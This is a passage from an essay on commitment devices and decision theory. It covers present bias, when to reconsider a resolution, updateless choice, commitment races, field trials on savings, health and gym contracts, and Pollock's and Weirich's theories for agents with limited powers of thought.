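| No device | withdraws, 8 | withdraws, 20 | 9.2 |
| Total lock | leaves it, 10 | leaves it, 10 | 10 |
| Penalty of 2 | leaves it, 10 | withdraws, 18 | 10.8 |

Like the fine for skipping exercise, the penalty has to be large enough. If her beta is really 0.5, she values the later 10 at only 5 and will pay the penalty of 2 every month. The average value then falls to 7.2, lower than with no device. A penalty of 5 avoids this and gives an average value of 10.5 at either level of bias.

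A lock is better if she can't tell an emergency from a temptation. Suppose she can persuade herself in any month that she desperately needs the money, so that a withdrawal worth 8 feels worth 20. Any penalty low enough to let her withdraw in a real emergency then won't stop her in a false one. With a penalty of 5, the average value falls to 4.2. If a bank demanded proof of the emergency and charged no penalty, the average value would be 11, minus the trouble of providing the proof.

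### When to reconsider a resolution

Someone who has only made a resolution must judge her own excuses for breaking it, so she needs rules for when to reconsider it. Richard Holton suggests some rules of thumb. Roughly, it is reasonable to reconsider a resolution if circumstances have changed so that it no longer serves its purpose, or have turned out to be different in important ways from what she expected. Reconsidering is also more reasonable if she has time to think and is thinking clearly. It is unreasonable to reconsider because of the inclinations she made the resolution to withstand, or when her judgement is worse than when she made it.

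Gauthier similarly allows people to change their minds if they misunderstood the situation when they committed themselves, if it has since become significantly different from what they reasonably expected, or if their values and priorities have changed. The last exception is risky for the runner, since wanting to stay in bed can easily feel like a change of priorities. Holton's rules handle her case better, because her resolution was meant to withstand that inclination.

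Gauthier also distinguishes a foolish commitment from one made on poor terms. Someone who promises to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting that she has to prepare for an important interview, would have done better to promise nothing. Gauthier thinks she can rationally break the promise if missing the meeting is only a minor inconvenience to the friend. But a buyer who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100 if the object is worth that much to the buyer. If people paid only when they still thought they had made the best possible bargain, nobody would trust their offers.

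A useful test for a private resolution is whether the person would have agreed beforehand to an exception for the present circumstances. On Sunday, the runner would have made an exception for an ice storm but not for a warm bed. The test can go wrong if she applies it at six in the morning, because she wants a particular answer when she guesses what she would have said. This is another reason to set exceptions in advance.

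### When something unforeseen has happened

Nobody can list every exception to a commitment in advance. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) starts from the fact that people make decisions using incomplete models. A decision tree is a diagram of possible choices and events, with a branch for each way things might go. Hammond calls a tree "enlivened" when it gains branches that the agent could not have described before. Models of unforeseen events usually assume a complete list of possibilities that at least the theorist knows, but Hammond's does not.

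Hammond illustrates this with the story of Odysseus and the Sirens. The decision tree used by earlier sailors had only two branches, a short route past the island and a long detour. They took the short route and discovered too late that the Sirens' song would keep them there until they died. A sailor who knew about the song would take the detour. The sorceress Circe then added a branch in which the whole crew blocked their ears with wax, and finally one in which the crew tied Odysseus to the mast so that he could listen safely. The story is usually used to illustrate changing preferences and the value of commitment devices. Hammond's version adds that the device was available only to someone who had learned about both the danger and the remedy. A sailor who had sworn to take the shortest route before learning about the Sirens would have died if he kept his oath.

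Hammond recommends that the agent make the best decision she can in her present tree, discard the branches that are no longer possible, add any new possibilities she has thought of, and repeat the process in the richer tree. Since she can't follow every branch to its end, she cuts some short and assigns each a number for how well she expects things to go from there. Chess programs evaluate positions in a similar way when they can't calculate the rest of the game.

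Such estimates can favour a softer commitment. Suppose that, counting only the events a saver can think of, a total lock is worth 10 and an account with a withdrawal penalty is worth 9.8. She also thinks there is a 5% chance of an event she can't describe that would make access to the money worth an extra 10. This adds 0.5 to the account with the penalty, making it the better choice at 10.3. The 5% is a guess, but leaving it out would mean assuming the chance is zero, and she could base it on how often unforeseen events have upset her plans before.

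Hammond's procedure helps an agent choose commitments but gives her no reason to keep one merely because she made it. At each point she chooses among the remaining options without reference to earlier plans. The hitchhiker could therefore use the procedure to decide whether to sign a contract in the desert, but not to justify paying in the city without a contract.

### Letting an updateless agent learn new possibilities

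An updateless agent has the opposite problem, because she sticks to her original policy even if the model she used to choose it left out something important. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) proposed open-minded updatelessness as a solution. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, she revises her original probabilities as if she had thought of it from the start. She then follows the policy that would have been best by the revised probabilities. She still doesn't abandon a policy because of ordinary evidence, such as how a coin has landed.

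Counterfactual mugging can show how this would work. The agent is committed to paying $100 on tails, because on heads the predictor gives $10,000 to people who would have paid. She then thinks, for the first time, of a different predictor, who also asks for $100 on tails but on heads gives $12,000 to people who would have refused. If she would have considered the two predictors equally likely, paying would have been worth 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $2,450 beforehand, and refusing would have been worth 0.25 × $12,000 = $3,000. So she now refuses, without using the fact that the coin landed tails in her reasoning.

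This seems a reasonable way to correct an ignorant commitment, but it is hard to separate new ideas from new evidence. Someone who first learns that a disease exists by catching it can't easily say how likely she would have thought it beforehand. If her present knowledge makes her estimate too high, she is updating after all. People may also look for new possibilities when they want to escape a commitment. The hitchhiker might think of one at the cash machine, so the driver would have to predict what will occur to her as well as how she will choose. Schmied doubts that the proposal works.

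### Races to commit first

If early commitments are likely to be ignorant ones, waiting to learn more seems sensible, but an agent that waits can lose out to a rival that commits first. Suppose two agents have to agree on how to divide $10. If neither commits, they take $5 each. If only one commits to demanding $9, the other sees this and accepts $1. If both commit to demanding $9 before seeing what the other has done, they get nothing.

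Let q be the chance that the other agent commits. Committing is worth 9(1 − q), and waiting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so committing is better when q is below 0.8. If each agent commits with probability 0.8, neither can gain by changing strategy. They reach deadlock 64% of the time and get $1.80 each on average, though each would get $5 if neither committed. Each also has reason to avoid finding out what the other has done, because an agent who learns that the other has committed does best to give way.

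Updateless choice seems to solve this problem, because an agent who would not give in to such a commitment removes the reason for making it. But two such agents can still be deadlocked if both have already committed. Some defenders of updateless choice think agents could avoid this by continuing to improve their policies as they think and by agreeing in advance on how to settle conflicts. That helps only if each can trust the other not to commit while it is still thinking.

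Committing to a rule for responding to the other agent is safer. For example, an agent dividing $10 with a rival could offer an equal split and accept a demand for $9 only half the time. A rival who demanded $9 would then get $4.50 on average, less than the $5 she would get by agreeing to the split. The two still deadlock whenever the agent refuses such a demand, and the rule works best if both have the same idea of a fair division. Agents who rush to adopt such rules may not have had time to find out whether they agree on what is fair.

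## Whether people choose and benefit from commitment devices as the theories predict

If people adopt commitment devices because they foresee their own lapses, most buyers should be people who know they have a self-control problem. Those with the worst problem should gain the most, as long as they know about it. Buyers should also end up better off on average, because they could have refused. These predictions must be roughly right if the view that ordinary decision theory already recommends binding oneself is to explain what people do as well as what they should do.

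Economists test the predictions by offering a commitment device to a randomly chosen group and comparing everyone in it, including those who refuse, with people who got no offer. This measures the effect of the offer on saving or smoking. It is harder to tell whether the people who signed up benefited, because the offer can raise average savings even if most of them lose money.

### Trials in which devices worked

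In the best-known savings trial, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered bank clients in the Philippines an account that stayed locked until a date or balance the client had chosen. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered Filipino smokers a harsher account, which they paid into for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. Anyone who failed lost the money to charity.

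*Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) compared a hard device with a soft one. The study recruited 1,232 men at high risk of HIV in bars in Zomba, a city in Malawi where testing is free and clinics see people without appointments. One group could stake $1.38, about half a day's income, on getting tested. A second could book a test at a time and clinic of their choice, with a reminder call two days before. A third could do both, and a control group could do neither.

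| Device | Accepted by | Effect of the offer | Did not follow through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | 28% | savings rose by 81% | 50% made no deposit after the first |
| Deposit for quitting smoking | 11% | 3 points more passed the test | 66% failed it and lost the money |
| Stake on getting an HIV test | about 50% | 8 points more got tested | 64% lost the stake |
| Appointment for an HIV test | about 67% | 16 points more got tested | nothing to lose |

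The effect of the smoking contract was still there in a surprise test at 12 months, half a year after the money had stopped being at risk. This is slightly awkward for Bénabou and Tirole, whose model implies that people learn nothing about their own willpower while a device controls them. But six months without nicotine may simply have made it easier to go on abstaining. (Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan is president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online.)

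In Malawi only 11% of the control group got tested, so the appointments more than doubled the rate. Adding a stake raised the effect to 18 percentage points, hardly more than the appointment alone. A man who misses an appointment wastes the clinic staff's time, so this result favours the view that people keep commitments because others are watching. The reminder must have helped too, but 67% of the men who got a reminder and were tested came on the exact day they had booked. A reminder alone should have brought them in on various days.

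Appointments also worked much better for men who had wanted to put up a stake but had not been given the chance. The theory of rational foresight predicts this, since these men seem to have known that they would otherwise put off the test. An appointment helps people carry out an intention, which people who don't want the treatment don't have. Derksen and colleagues mention a trial in which appointments did not increase Covid vaccination among people who were mostly reluctant to get it.

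J-PAL's *Commitments to Save* (2021) reviews 21 savings products from 12 randomised trials in seven African and Asian countries. More than 20% of the people offered each product took it up, and many of them saved more. It is less clear whether they wanted to be bound. In one Kenyan trial, 87% of small traders opened an account with high withdrawal fees, but opening it was free and they previously had no bank account. In another, 74% used a metal savings box when they held the key themselves, and 65% when a charity held it. Pupils in Uganda saved more when they would get the money back as cash than when they would get school vouchers.

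Some savers may also want a lock so that they can turn down relatives who ask for money. Demand for locks for that reason would be weak evidence about self-control. The best evidence of foresight in the review comes from Kenyan farmers who could choose when a field officer would return to sell them fertiliser. 44% of them asked for a visit straight after the harvest, when they would still have cash. About 12% of the people offered the box with the charity's lock asked the charity to keep the key after the trial.

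### Whether a high failure rate means that people chose badly

Derksen and colleagues calculate that in the average study of money staked on health, 65% of people lose their stake. The prediction that buyers benefit could still be true, because a gamble that usually loses can be worth taking.

If the offer of the smoking contract affected only the people who accepted it, about 27 of every 100 who signed stopped smoking because of the contract, since 11% accepted and the overall effect was 3 percentage points. Another 66 failed the test and lost an average of 277 pesos each. These losses come to about 680 pesos for every extra person who quit. That was roughly a week's wages for a poor worker, and most smokers who want to stop would presumably consider that a good price for quitting.

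The same calculation gives a worse result for the stakes in Malawi. For every 100 men who put up a stake, about 16 got tested because of it, 20 would have got tested anyway, and 64 lost their $1.38. Most of these men were made worse off, as Derksen and colleagues say. Still, a man who knew the odds could reasonably have put up a stake if getting tested was worth more than about $5.50 to him, or two days' income. Booking an appointment would have been better, because it increased testing by 23 percentage points among those who made one and put no money at risk.

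John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, gives stronger evidence that buyers make mistakes. Her trial gave 913 people in poor areas of the southern Philippines a free savings account and help making a savings plan. Half could then commit to fixed instalments and choose the penalty, paid to charity, for missing them. Another quarter could open a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested.

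By the date of their goals, people who had been offered the instalment account had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, which had saved an average of 27. The locked account raised savings by 148 pesos. But 55% of those who signed up for the instalment account defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, around a day's wage or more, and 79% of those who opened the locked account never made another deposit.

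Signing up could have been a good choice even with a default rate of 55%. A woman who knew she had a 45% chance of completing the plan, and who would save nothing without it, would be right to sign if completing it was worth more than 1.22 times the penalty (0.55 / 0.45). The timing of the defaults is stronger evidence that people chose badly. If illness or lost income had caused the defaults, they should have been spread over the months of the plan, but more than half came immediately after the account was opened. Most clients either stopped at once or paid every instalment.

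John's explanation is that many clients chose penalties too low to make them follow through, like the exerciser who thinks a fine of 0.1 will be enough. She tested this with a measure of self-knowledge that combined how inconsistent people's choices were over time with how much temptation they said they felt. Among people who were equally inconsistent, those with more self-knowledge were less likely to sign, but when they did, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less often.

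The people who knew their weakness chose less commitment, the reverse of the simple prediction. A more careful version of the theory allows this, because someone who knows that only a very large penalty would make her keep the commitment may think such a penalty too risky when her income is uncertain. But that version is compatible with either result, so evidence on who signs up can't confirm it. Evidence on who keeps the contract is more useful, and in John's trial it supported the theory. It suggests that ordinary decision theory gives good advice to people who know themselves well but can harm those who know themselves only fairly well.

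### People who commit to going more and to going less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Someone without a self-control problem has no reason to choose the conditional payment, but 49% of members did. The share was 64% for a target of 8 visits and 32% for a target of 16. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit contract made 3.51 more visits on average than they otherwise would have.

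Carrera and colleagues also offered the members $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, including about half of the people who had taken a contract to go more. A person could conceivably want protection against exercising too much, but is unlikely to want protection against exercising too little as well. The demand for contracts to go more is therefore weaker support for the theory than it would previously have seemed.

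Carrera and colleagues think that many members misjudged what the contracts were worth to them. Such errors can create a lot of demand even if people underrate the contracts as often as they overrate them. Suppose that each contract is worth −$5 to everyone, and that people's estimates are centered on that value, with a standard deviation of $5 for careful people and $20 for careless people. Then 16% of the careful people will overrate a contract enough to accept it, and so will 40% of the careless ones. If there are equal numbers of each, 28% of members will accept a contract that benefits nobody. The careless will accept more contracts to go more and more contracts to go less, so people who accept one kind will be more likely than others to accept the other, as they were in the gym data.

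Another part of the experiment showed that the members were at least partly aware of their self-control problems. A person who expects to go 8 times and has no self-control problem should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she would pay more than that, she must want the incentive to change her behavior. On average, members valued getting themselves to the gym one more time at $1.78, but those with a stronger desire to influence their later choices were hardly more likely to take a commitment contract.

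In the beta-delta model, the average gym member had a beta of 0.55 but thought it was 0.84. Carrera and colleagues estimated the long-run benefit of a visit at $9.66. The average member therefore expected to go whenever the effort felt smaller than $8.11 (0.84 × $9.66), but actually went only when it felt smaller than $5.31 (0.55 × $9.66). Some members first saw a record of their past visits and a warning that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. This lowered their estimate of their own beta from 0.86 to 0.78 and made them less likely to take a contract to go more.

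That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people sign because they recognise their weakness. It makes sense if many had signed because they expected to meet the target easily, and the warning made them doubt it. They had reason to doubt it, because Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the 8-, 12- and 16-visit contracts lost the equivalent of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 each, judged by their long-run interests. A contract can increase attendance and still leave people worse off. The 3.51 extra visits, valued at $9.66 each, are worth about $34, so a 43% chance of missing the target and losing $80 is enough to cancel the gain, even ignoring the effort of going. A small payment for each visit, offered to everyone, would have increased attendance as much and done more good.

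Carrera and colleagues don't claim that the same is true of every device, and other trials have found different results about who signs up. Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan found that data-entry workers who behaved inconsistently over time chose contracts more often, but only after using them repeatedly. Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger found that the shoppers who changed their food orders most were the least likely to commit. Of the 33 studies of take-up that Carrera and colleagues collected, only 17 mentioned that confusion or a wish to please the experimenter might have affected the results.

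The study of data-entry workers provides the best defense of ordinary decision theory, which is that people may learn from experience which contracts suit them. If so, most trials are a poor test of the theory, because they make only a first offer. But the theory originally assumed foresight, and learning by trial and error is closer to what Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulated agents do.

### Overpaying for devices and refusing useful ones

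A person who knows her weakness can also overestimate it. Ek and Samahita (2022), in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, paid people $0.50 for each line of blurred Greek letters they copied correctly in 15 minutes, while YouTube videos on subjects they liked played in pop-up windows and stayed available at the bottom of the screen. Beforehand, participants could bid up to $1 to have the videos removed. A bid bought only a chance of removal, so 94% of participants still faced the videos, and Ek and Samahita could compare their bids with what the temptation actually cost them.

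Forty per cent of the participants bid something. Of those who faced the videos, 19% had bid more than the earnings they later lost and 48% had bid less. When Ek and Samahita also allowed for the mental effort of resisting, the figures were 17% and 24%. So some people overpay to remove temptation, mostly because they underestimate how well they will work. But the total losses from bidding too little were nearly five times as large as those from bidding too much. Both errors are evidence against accurate foresight, and models of naive agents predict the larger one, bidding too little.

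People can also lose money by refusing a device. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) studied around 4,500 customers of a Mexico City pawnbroker. A borrower normally leaves gold as security and can repay at any time within three months. If she doesn't repay in full, she loses the gold and anything she has already paid, which happens with 44% of loans. Some borrowers in the study got this usual contract, others got one with three monthly instalments and a 2% fee for paying one late, and a third group could choose between the two.

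Only 11% of the third group chose instalments. Yet borrowers who were required to pay in instalments were 7.7 percentage points less likely to default, and their borrowing costs were 19% lower. Because the trial included all three groups, DiTraglia and colleagues could also estimate the effect on people who would have refused the contract, which was an average saving of 192 pesos. The estimate for willing borrowers is too imprecise to show whether they would have gained more or less.

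Instalments may lower a borrower's costs but still leave her worse off if she badly needs the cash in the meantime. But impatience alone would justify refusing them only if she discounted the future at more than 1,000% a year. DiTraglia and colleagues suspect that borrowers refuse because they are overconfident. Borrowers put their chance of recovering the gold at 92% on average, and 72% said they were completely certain, but 42% of these certain borrowers defaulted under the usual contract. The savings seemed to be concentrated among the certain borrowers. But neither certainty nor a rough survey measure of present bias predicted who would choose instalments.

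This counts against any theory on which people get the devices they need by asking for them. It also matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an ideal agent acts as if already committed, because they assume agents can foresee what they will do. A borrower who is sure she will repay sees no difference between her present character and a more reliable one, so she sees no reason to change.

Another group of borrowers got the same monthly schedule but no late fee, and the schedule made no detectable difference to what they did. This counts against the view that plans bind without outside help, though the lender had drawn up the schedule, and borrowers might have kept better to plans of their own. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes a similar contrast in online education. Students studied more regularly when they could enter a platform only if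 they had booked a study session, whereas an earlier trial had found no effect from merely encouraging students to schedule their work. The comparison is loose, because the two schemes ran in different settings and the later one did not assign students at random.

A small fee for late payment and a booked appointment both worked well, while a schedule alone did not. The appointments in Malawi carried no fine, so money isn't essential, but in each successful case somebody else would notice a lapse. If-then plans have modest effects on people who act alone, but the reputation view explains the larger effects more easily than the view that a decision alone binds the person who makes it.

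### Why people seldom buy commitment

Outside experiments, devices that do nothing except restrict their owner are rare. Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, asked whether this was a problem for the theory of present bias. In his model of procrastination, the demand for commitment depends on how much the value of a person's time varies, how harmful delay is, how naive she is, and the device's price. With realistic values, the drawbacks of committing often outweighed the benefits she perceived.

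An example shows how variation in the cost of time can remove the demand for commitment devices. Suppose that a woman with a beta of 0.7 has a form to fill in, and each day of delay causes her a loss of 1 later. If the form always takes an effort of 6, she would rather do it tomorrow, because that feels like 0.7 × (1 + 6) = 4.9, which is less than 6. She will do it today only if she expects to leave it for three days otherwise, because that delay feels like 0.7 × (3 + 6) = 6.3, which is more than 6. A sophisticated agent may therefore put the form off for up to two days, and a device that made her fill it in at once would spare her a loss of up to 2.

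Now suppose the effort is 2 on a quiet day and 10 on a busy one, and each is equally likely. The best plan is to wait for a quiet day, which takes an average delay of one day and gives an average total cost of 3. She will follow this plan without any help. On a quiet day she fills in the form, because the effort is 2 and waiting would feel like a cost of 0.7 × (1 + 3) = 2.8. Although she is as present-biased as before, a deadline would now only hurt her, because binding herself to a fixed day would raise her average cost to 6.

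A naive agent wouldn't buy the device in either case, because she expects to fill in the form tomorrow. The theory therefore predicts few buyers among people who know themselves poorly or have unpredictable lives. This answers the objection that hardly anyone buys commitment, and it fits Strotz's guess that people value keeping their options open.

This defence of the theory creates a different problem. Carrera and colleagues prove that even moderate uncertainty should leave very little demand for commitment contracts. Yet 64% of gym members took the easiest contract, far more than that result predicts, which makes errors of judgement a more plausible explanation for their choice. Many people also lose interest in committing when they have to pay for it. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports that most participants in an experiment on privacy choices decided in advance when doing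 so was free. A small charge for deciding in advance led many to postpone the decision, and this shift was larger than the shift towards deciding in advance when the charge was for postponing.

Nobody knows yet how stable demand for commitment is from day to day or across different ways of measuring it. Suchy and Toussaert (2024) registered a study, *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, in which about 200 people at Oxford would rate seven food-ordering menus, some with fewer temptations than others. They planned to ask for the ratings twice and by three methods: a ranking, a price and a series of paired choices. The study ran in November 2024, but its registry entry, last updated in August 2025, lists no results.

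Some people may also bind themselves for reasons other than fear of a lapse. In the laboratory tasks of *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could commit to a larger reward that required effort or waiting. Even when they were free to give up on it after starting, they hardly ever did. They committed more often when the larger reward was worth more to them, which suggests that ruling out the easy option made the harder one more attractive. This resembles how Bratman's planning agents settle a question so that they can stop comparing the options.

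Most of the commitment in ordinary life may come from institutions that people join for other reasons. A mortgage, for example, forces its holder to save. Laibson's *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) suggests that even naive people, who don't foresee their own self-control problems, can end up with useful restrictions if they choose organisations whose members have done well. But this works only where somebody profits from offering the restriction. The pawnbroker earned more from borrowers who defaulted, and DiTraglia and colleagues estimate that instalments would have cut its profit per borrower by 12% to 19%.

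### Patient people with poor foresight

All of this assumes that people who abandon their plans have a self-control problem. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) shows that a perfectly patient person could also abandon her plans because she can't foresee the future clearly.

Imagine that she estimates how good a future reward will be by picturing it. She knows that her picture is unreliable, so she moves her estimate towards what such rewards are usually worth. The further off the reward is, the less she trusts the picture and the more she moves the estimate. If rewards are usually worth about zero to her, and the variance of her errors grows in proportion to the delay, then on average

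estimated value = true value / (1 + a × delay).

Here *a* is the variance of her errors for one day's delay, divided by the variance of the true values. If *a* is 1, this is the hyperbolic formula in Ainslie's theory. So she will usually take 6 units today over 10 tomorrow, though five days earlier she would more often have chosen the 10.

Her choices reverse just as a present-biased person's do, but she would never pay for a commitment device. Five days ahead, she leans towards the 10 but knows that she will see both rewards more clearly on the day, so she expects that leaving the choice open can only help. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that this may be why markets offer so few commitment devices.

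Somebody who could see both rewards clearly would still want to make her wait, because 10 is more than 6. So a rule that she would refuse might make her better off, as compulsory instalments did for the reluctant borrowers. The pawnshop borrowers fit the model only loosely, though, because they were far too optimistic, not just unsure. The model also implies that seeing the future more clearly would help her as much as a rule would. Some evidence supports this. People divide work between today and a later date more patiently if they have had an hour to think about it. Monkeys seem to discount rewards by 10% a second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a similar task that resembles looking for food.

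If Gabaix and Laibson are right, a change of mind is weak evidence that someone needs binding, which undermines the first step of the usual argument for devices. Their account is also a problem for Ainslie's, because the experiments on grouped choices don't distinguish the two. Estimates that follow the same curve add up to the same totals. It also becomes harder to meet den Hartogh's condition for a binding plan, that the person judged better when she made it.

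Poor foresight can't fully explain why people choose commitment devices, and Gabaix and Laibson don't claim that it does. The gym members who valued an extra visit at $1.78 wanted to change their later behavior, which people who only forecast poorly would not want to do. In a trial by Frank Schilbach that John describes, 32% of drinkers chose payments that depended on staying sober, even when choosing them meant giving up money. Errors may explain some of these choices, but probably not all.

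Whether the runner should sign a penalty contract depends on which of the two explanations is right. If she has never been out at six in the morning, her reluctance when the alarm rings may reflect something about the cold that she couldn't have imagined on Sunday, and the contract would stop her from acting on it. After a year of the same alarm, she has little left to learn about the cold. If she still plans every Sunday to run the next morning and still goes back to sleep when the alarm rings, poor foresight is no longer a likely explanation, and she has a better reason to sign.

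## What a decision theory that people could follow would have to contain

A runner who has gone back to sleep every Monday for a year has evidence about how she is likely to act, and a theory of choice for people should help her use it. CDT, EDT and FDT offer little help, because they usually rank the options of an agent who will do whatever she decides. The philosophers John Pollock and Paul Weirich developed theories for agents with more realistic limits. Each theory has consequences for when to bind oneself, though commitment devices were not their main subject.

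### Judging plans instead of acts

In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), Pollock asks what he should do "with all my actual cognitive limitations", mainly meaning limits on memory and calculation. His theory judges plans instead of single acts. In *Against Optimality*, he gives the example of an agent who has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once might damage the springs but still has a higher expected value than carrying either metal alone. If there is time for two trips, the best plan is to carry the gold and then the silver, although neither trip would be the best choice by itself.

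Pollock also argues that there is usually no best plan. Suppose a robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is nearer. Going to the second office and then recharging the battery is worth more than just going to the first. Going to the first and then recharging is worth more still. You can nearly always beat a plan by adding useful steps to a rival plan. A plan for every possible situation would avoid this problem, but no real agent could construct one. An agent that noticed only 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for 2^300 (about 10^90) situations.

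Pollock's agent therefore starts from the plans she has adopted but not yet carried out, which together make up her master plan, M. She should make a change C to it if

EV(M after C) − EV(M) > 0,

where EV is expected value. The change may add plans, drop them or do both, as when a driver discovers cheaper petrol and abandons her earlier plan for filling up. She could go on looking for improvements for ever, so she acts on the best plan she has found so far and replaces it if she finds a better one.

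This gives a plan some protection against temptation. Outside the bar, Ulysses values the evening inside at 11 and going home at 10. If a hangover would also take 2 off the value of his plans for tomorrow, going in would lower the value of his master plan by 1, so he should walk on. If he has no plans for tomorrow, going in raises its value by 1, and he should abandon his plan to go home, because having made that plan is not in itself a reason to keep it. The hitchhiker in the city can likewise improve her master plan by $1,000 by deleting the step of paying the driver.

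The philosopher Adam Morton, reviewing *Thinking about Acting*, points out that Pollock treats a person's broad life plan differently. The person keeps the plan as long as it serves its purpose and seems likely to give good enough results. That rule might keep someone in a career despite passing doubts, but it is too loose to settle whether Ulysses should have a drink.

### Forward causation and failed attempts

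Pollock's theory is a form of CDT. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, defines the causal probability of an outcome O, given an act A, as the sum of

P(W) × P(O | A and W)

over every possible state of the world, W, up to the moment of the act. The act may be evidence about W, but it doesn't change P(W).

Pollock illustrates this with an imagined gene that makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that 20% of people have the gene and all of them get cancer, which has a value of −100. Half of smokers have the gene, but only 5% of non-smokers do, and the pleasure of smoking has a value of 1. If a person treats her choice as evidence about her genes, the expected value of smoking is 1 − 50 = −49 and that of abstaining is −5. On Pollock's definition, the chance of having the gene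 is 20% either way, so the expected values are −19 for smoking and −20 for abstaining.

Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that the standard arguments for taking one box or both are incomplete because they don't consider how the predictor makes the prediction. He thinks that considering this supports a form of CDT. Like other forms of CDT, his theory implies that the hitchhiker should accept a binding contract in the desert but keep the money if she reaches the city without one.

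Pollock's other correction to the standard theory is more useful for commitment. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) considers someone who would rather see a film than read a book at home, but thinks there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The expected value of going to the film ignores the strike, because it averages only over what happens if she gets there. If the film is worth 10, the book 6 and a wasted wait at the bus stop 1, setting out for the film is worth 5.5, so she should read.

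A likely lapse lowers the value of a resolution in the same way, even though the runner who lapses is able to get up at six. A theory for people has to extend Pollock's correction from actions they may be unable to take to actions they could take but probably won't. White's argument that a person may plan around her own cruel phone call helps justify that extension.

### Correcting the mistakes one can

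Weirich stays closer to the standard theory. Morton (2005), reviewing Weirich's *Realistic Decision Theory*, sets out its two main rules. An agent who makes mistakes but can think without much constraint should correct the relevant mistakes she can and then maximise expected utility. An agent with limited powers of thought should make a reasonable effort to correct them and then maximise expected utility. An agent has to take as given any mistakes she cannot correct, such as a bad habit she is powerless to change.

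These rules can recommend a device to someone who is powerless against a habit, but most people who lapse are not powerless. Morton imagines a person who would do best to choose A now and B later, but who will disastrously fail to choose B. She could easily correct that mistake, but she won't. For Ulysses, A is taking his usual route and B is walking past the bar. If the rules require him to assume that he will correct the mistake, he takes the usual route and ends up drinking. If they allow him to take the lapse as given, he takes a longer route that avoids the bar. Morton is not sure which answer Weirich would give, and only the second is safe for a person to use.

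Weirich's views on predictors are clearer. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory*, he accepts that a rational person should prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box. He still regards the act of taking one box as irrational. Someone who takes both boxes may have prepared badly, but she acts rationally given the situation she is then in.

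Weirich also holds that a series of choices is rational if each choice in it is, because a person directly controls only the choice in front of her. Pollock, by contrast, justifies the trip with the gold by the plan it belongs to. The two approaches can conflict under some forms of CDT. Schwarz describes a case in which these theories make a plan rational to choose but not to carry out, even for an ideal agent whose basic desires are stable.

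Bermúdez (2010) argues that making room for resolute choice creates a conflict between using decision theory to assess choices and using it to guide them. Resolute choice looks compelling when we assess a person's choices from outside, but she can't take that outside view when she has to act. Buchak (2009), reviewing Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, lists prediction as a third use. A theory for limited agents has to include prediction rather than leave it to psychologists, because its advice to a person depends on what she will do next. It should also give most of that advice before temptation arrives.

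### Forecasting one's own lapses

The need for a forecast follows from expected value. Weirich points out that the value of a decision depends on the chance of carrying it out as well as on the value of the act. Driving through a flooded road may be the quickest way home, but deciding to do so may be a mistake if the water could swamp the car.

The method for forecasting one's own behavior has to come from psychology. Expected-value reasoning doesn't correct the probabilities people put into it, which are often inaccurate. Among the Mexican pawnshop customers who were completely certain they would repay, 42% defaulted. Updateless reasoning doesn't correct these forecasts either, because it identifies the best policy without showing whether the person will follow it.

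A saver can allow for overconfidence by starting from other people's record and giving her own more weight as it grows. Suppose that savers like her lapse in 40% of months, and she gives this figure the same weight as ten months of her own experience. After four months with one lapse, her estimate is (4 + 1) / (10 + 4), or about 36%, compared with 25% from her own record alone. The weight of ten months is a judgement, and it should be lower if her circumstances are unlike other people's. The same method would help a pessimist who overpays to remove temptation, because it would lower her estimate of how often she will lapse.

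### Which choices belong together

A saver who is about to make an exception needs to know whether today's choice is one of many. She can count how many of the last 30 similar occasions her reason would have applied to. If "I've had a hard week" would have applied to 20 of them and a broken boiler to only one, the first reason puts today's choice in a recurring class.

She then has to estimate how strongly the choices are linked. Suppose withdrawing money this month feels $20 better than leaving it, 11 months of the year remain, and each later lapse would lose her $60. She should leave the money alone if withdrawing it would raise the chance of a lapse in each later month by more than 20 / (11 × 60), or about 3 percentage points. If she instead follows the rule of acting as if each decision carried 10% of the value of repeating it indefinitely, she is guessing how strong the link is.

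If she relies on her record, she may overestimate how much one lapse causes later ones. Suppose she lapses in 50% of the months that follow a lapse and in 30% of the others. Long periods of stress may be causing several lapses in a row, just as the gene in Pollock's example causes both smoking and cancer. In that case, today's lapse would predict later ones without causing them.

CDT, EDT and FDT can all give her a reason to group her choices, though they differ on whether a link of this kind counts. She can't learn from any of them how closely her reasoning when tired in March resembles her reasoning in October.

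### Who is predicting, and how well

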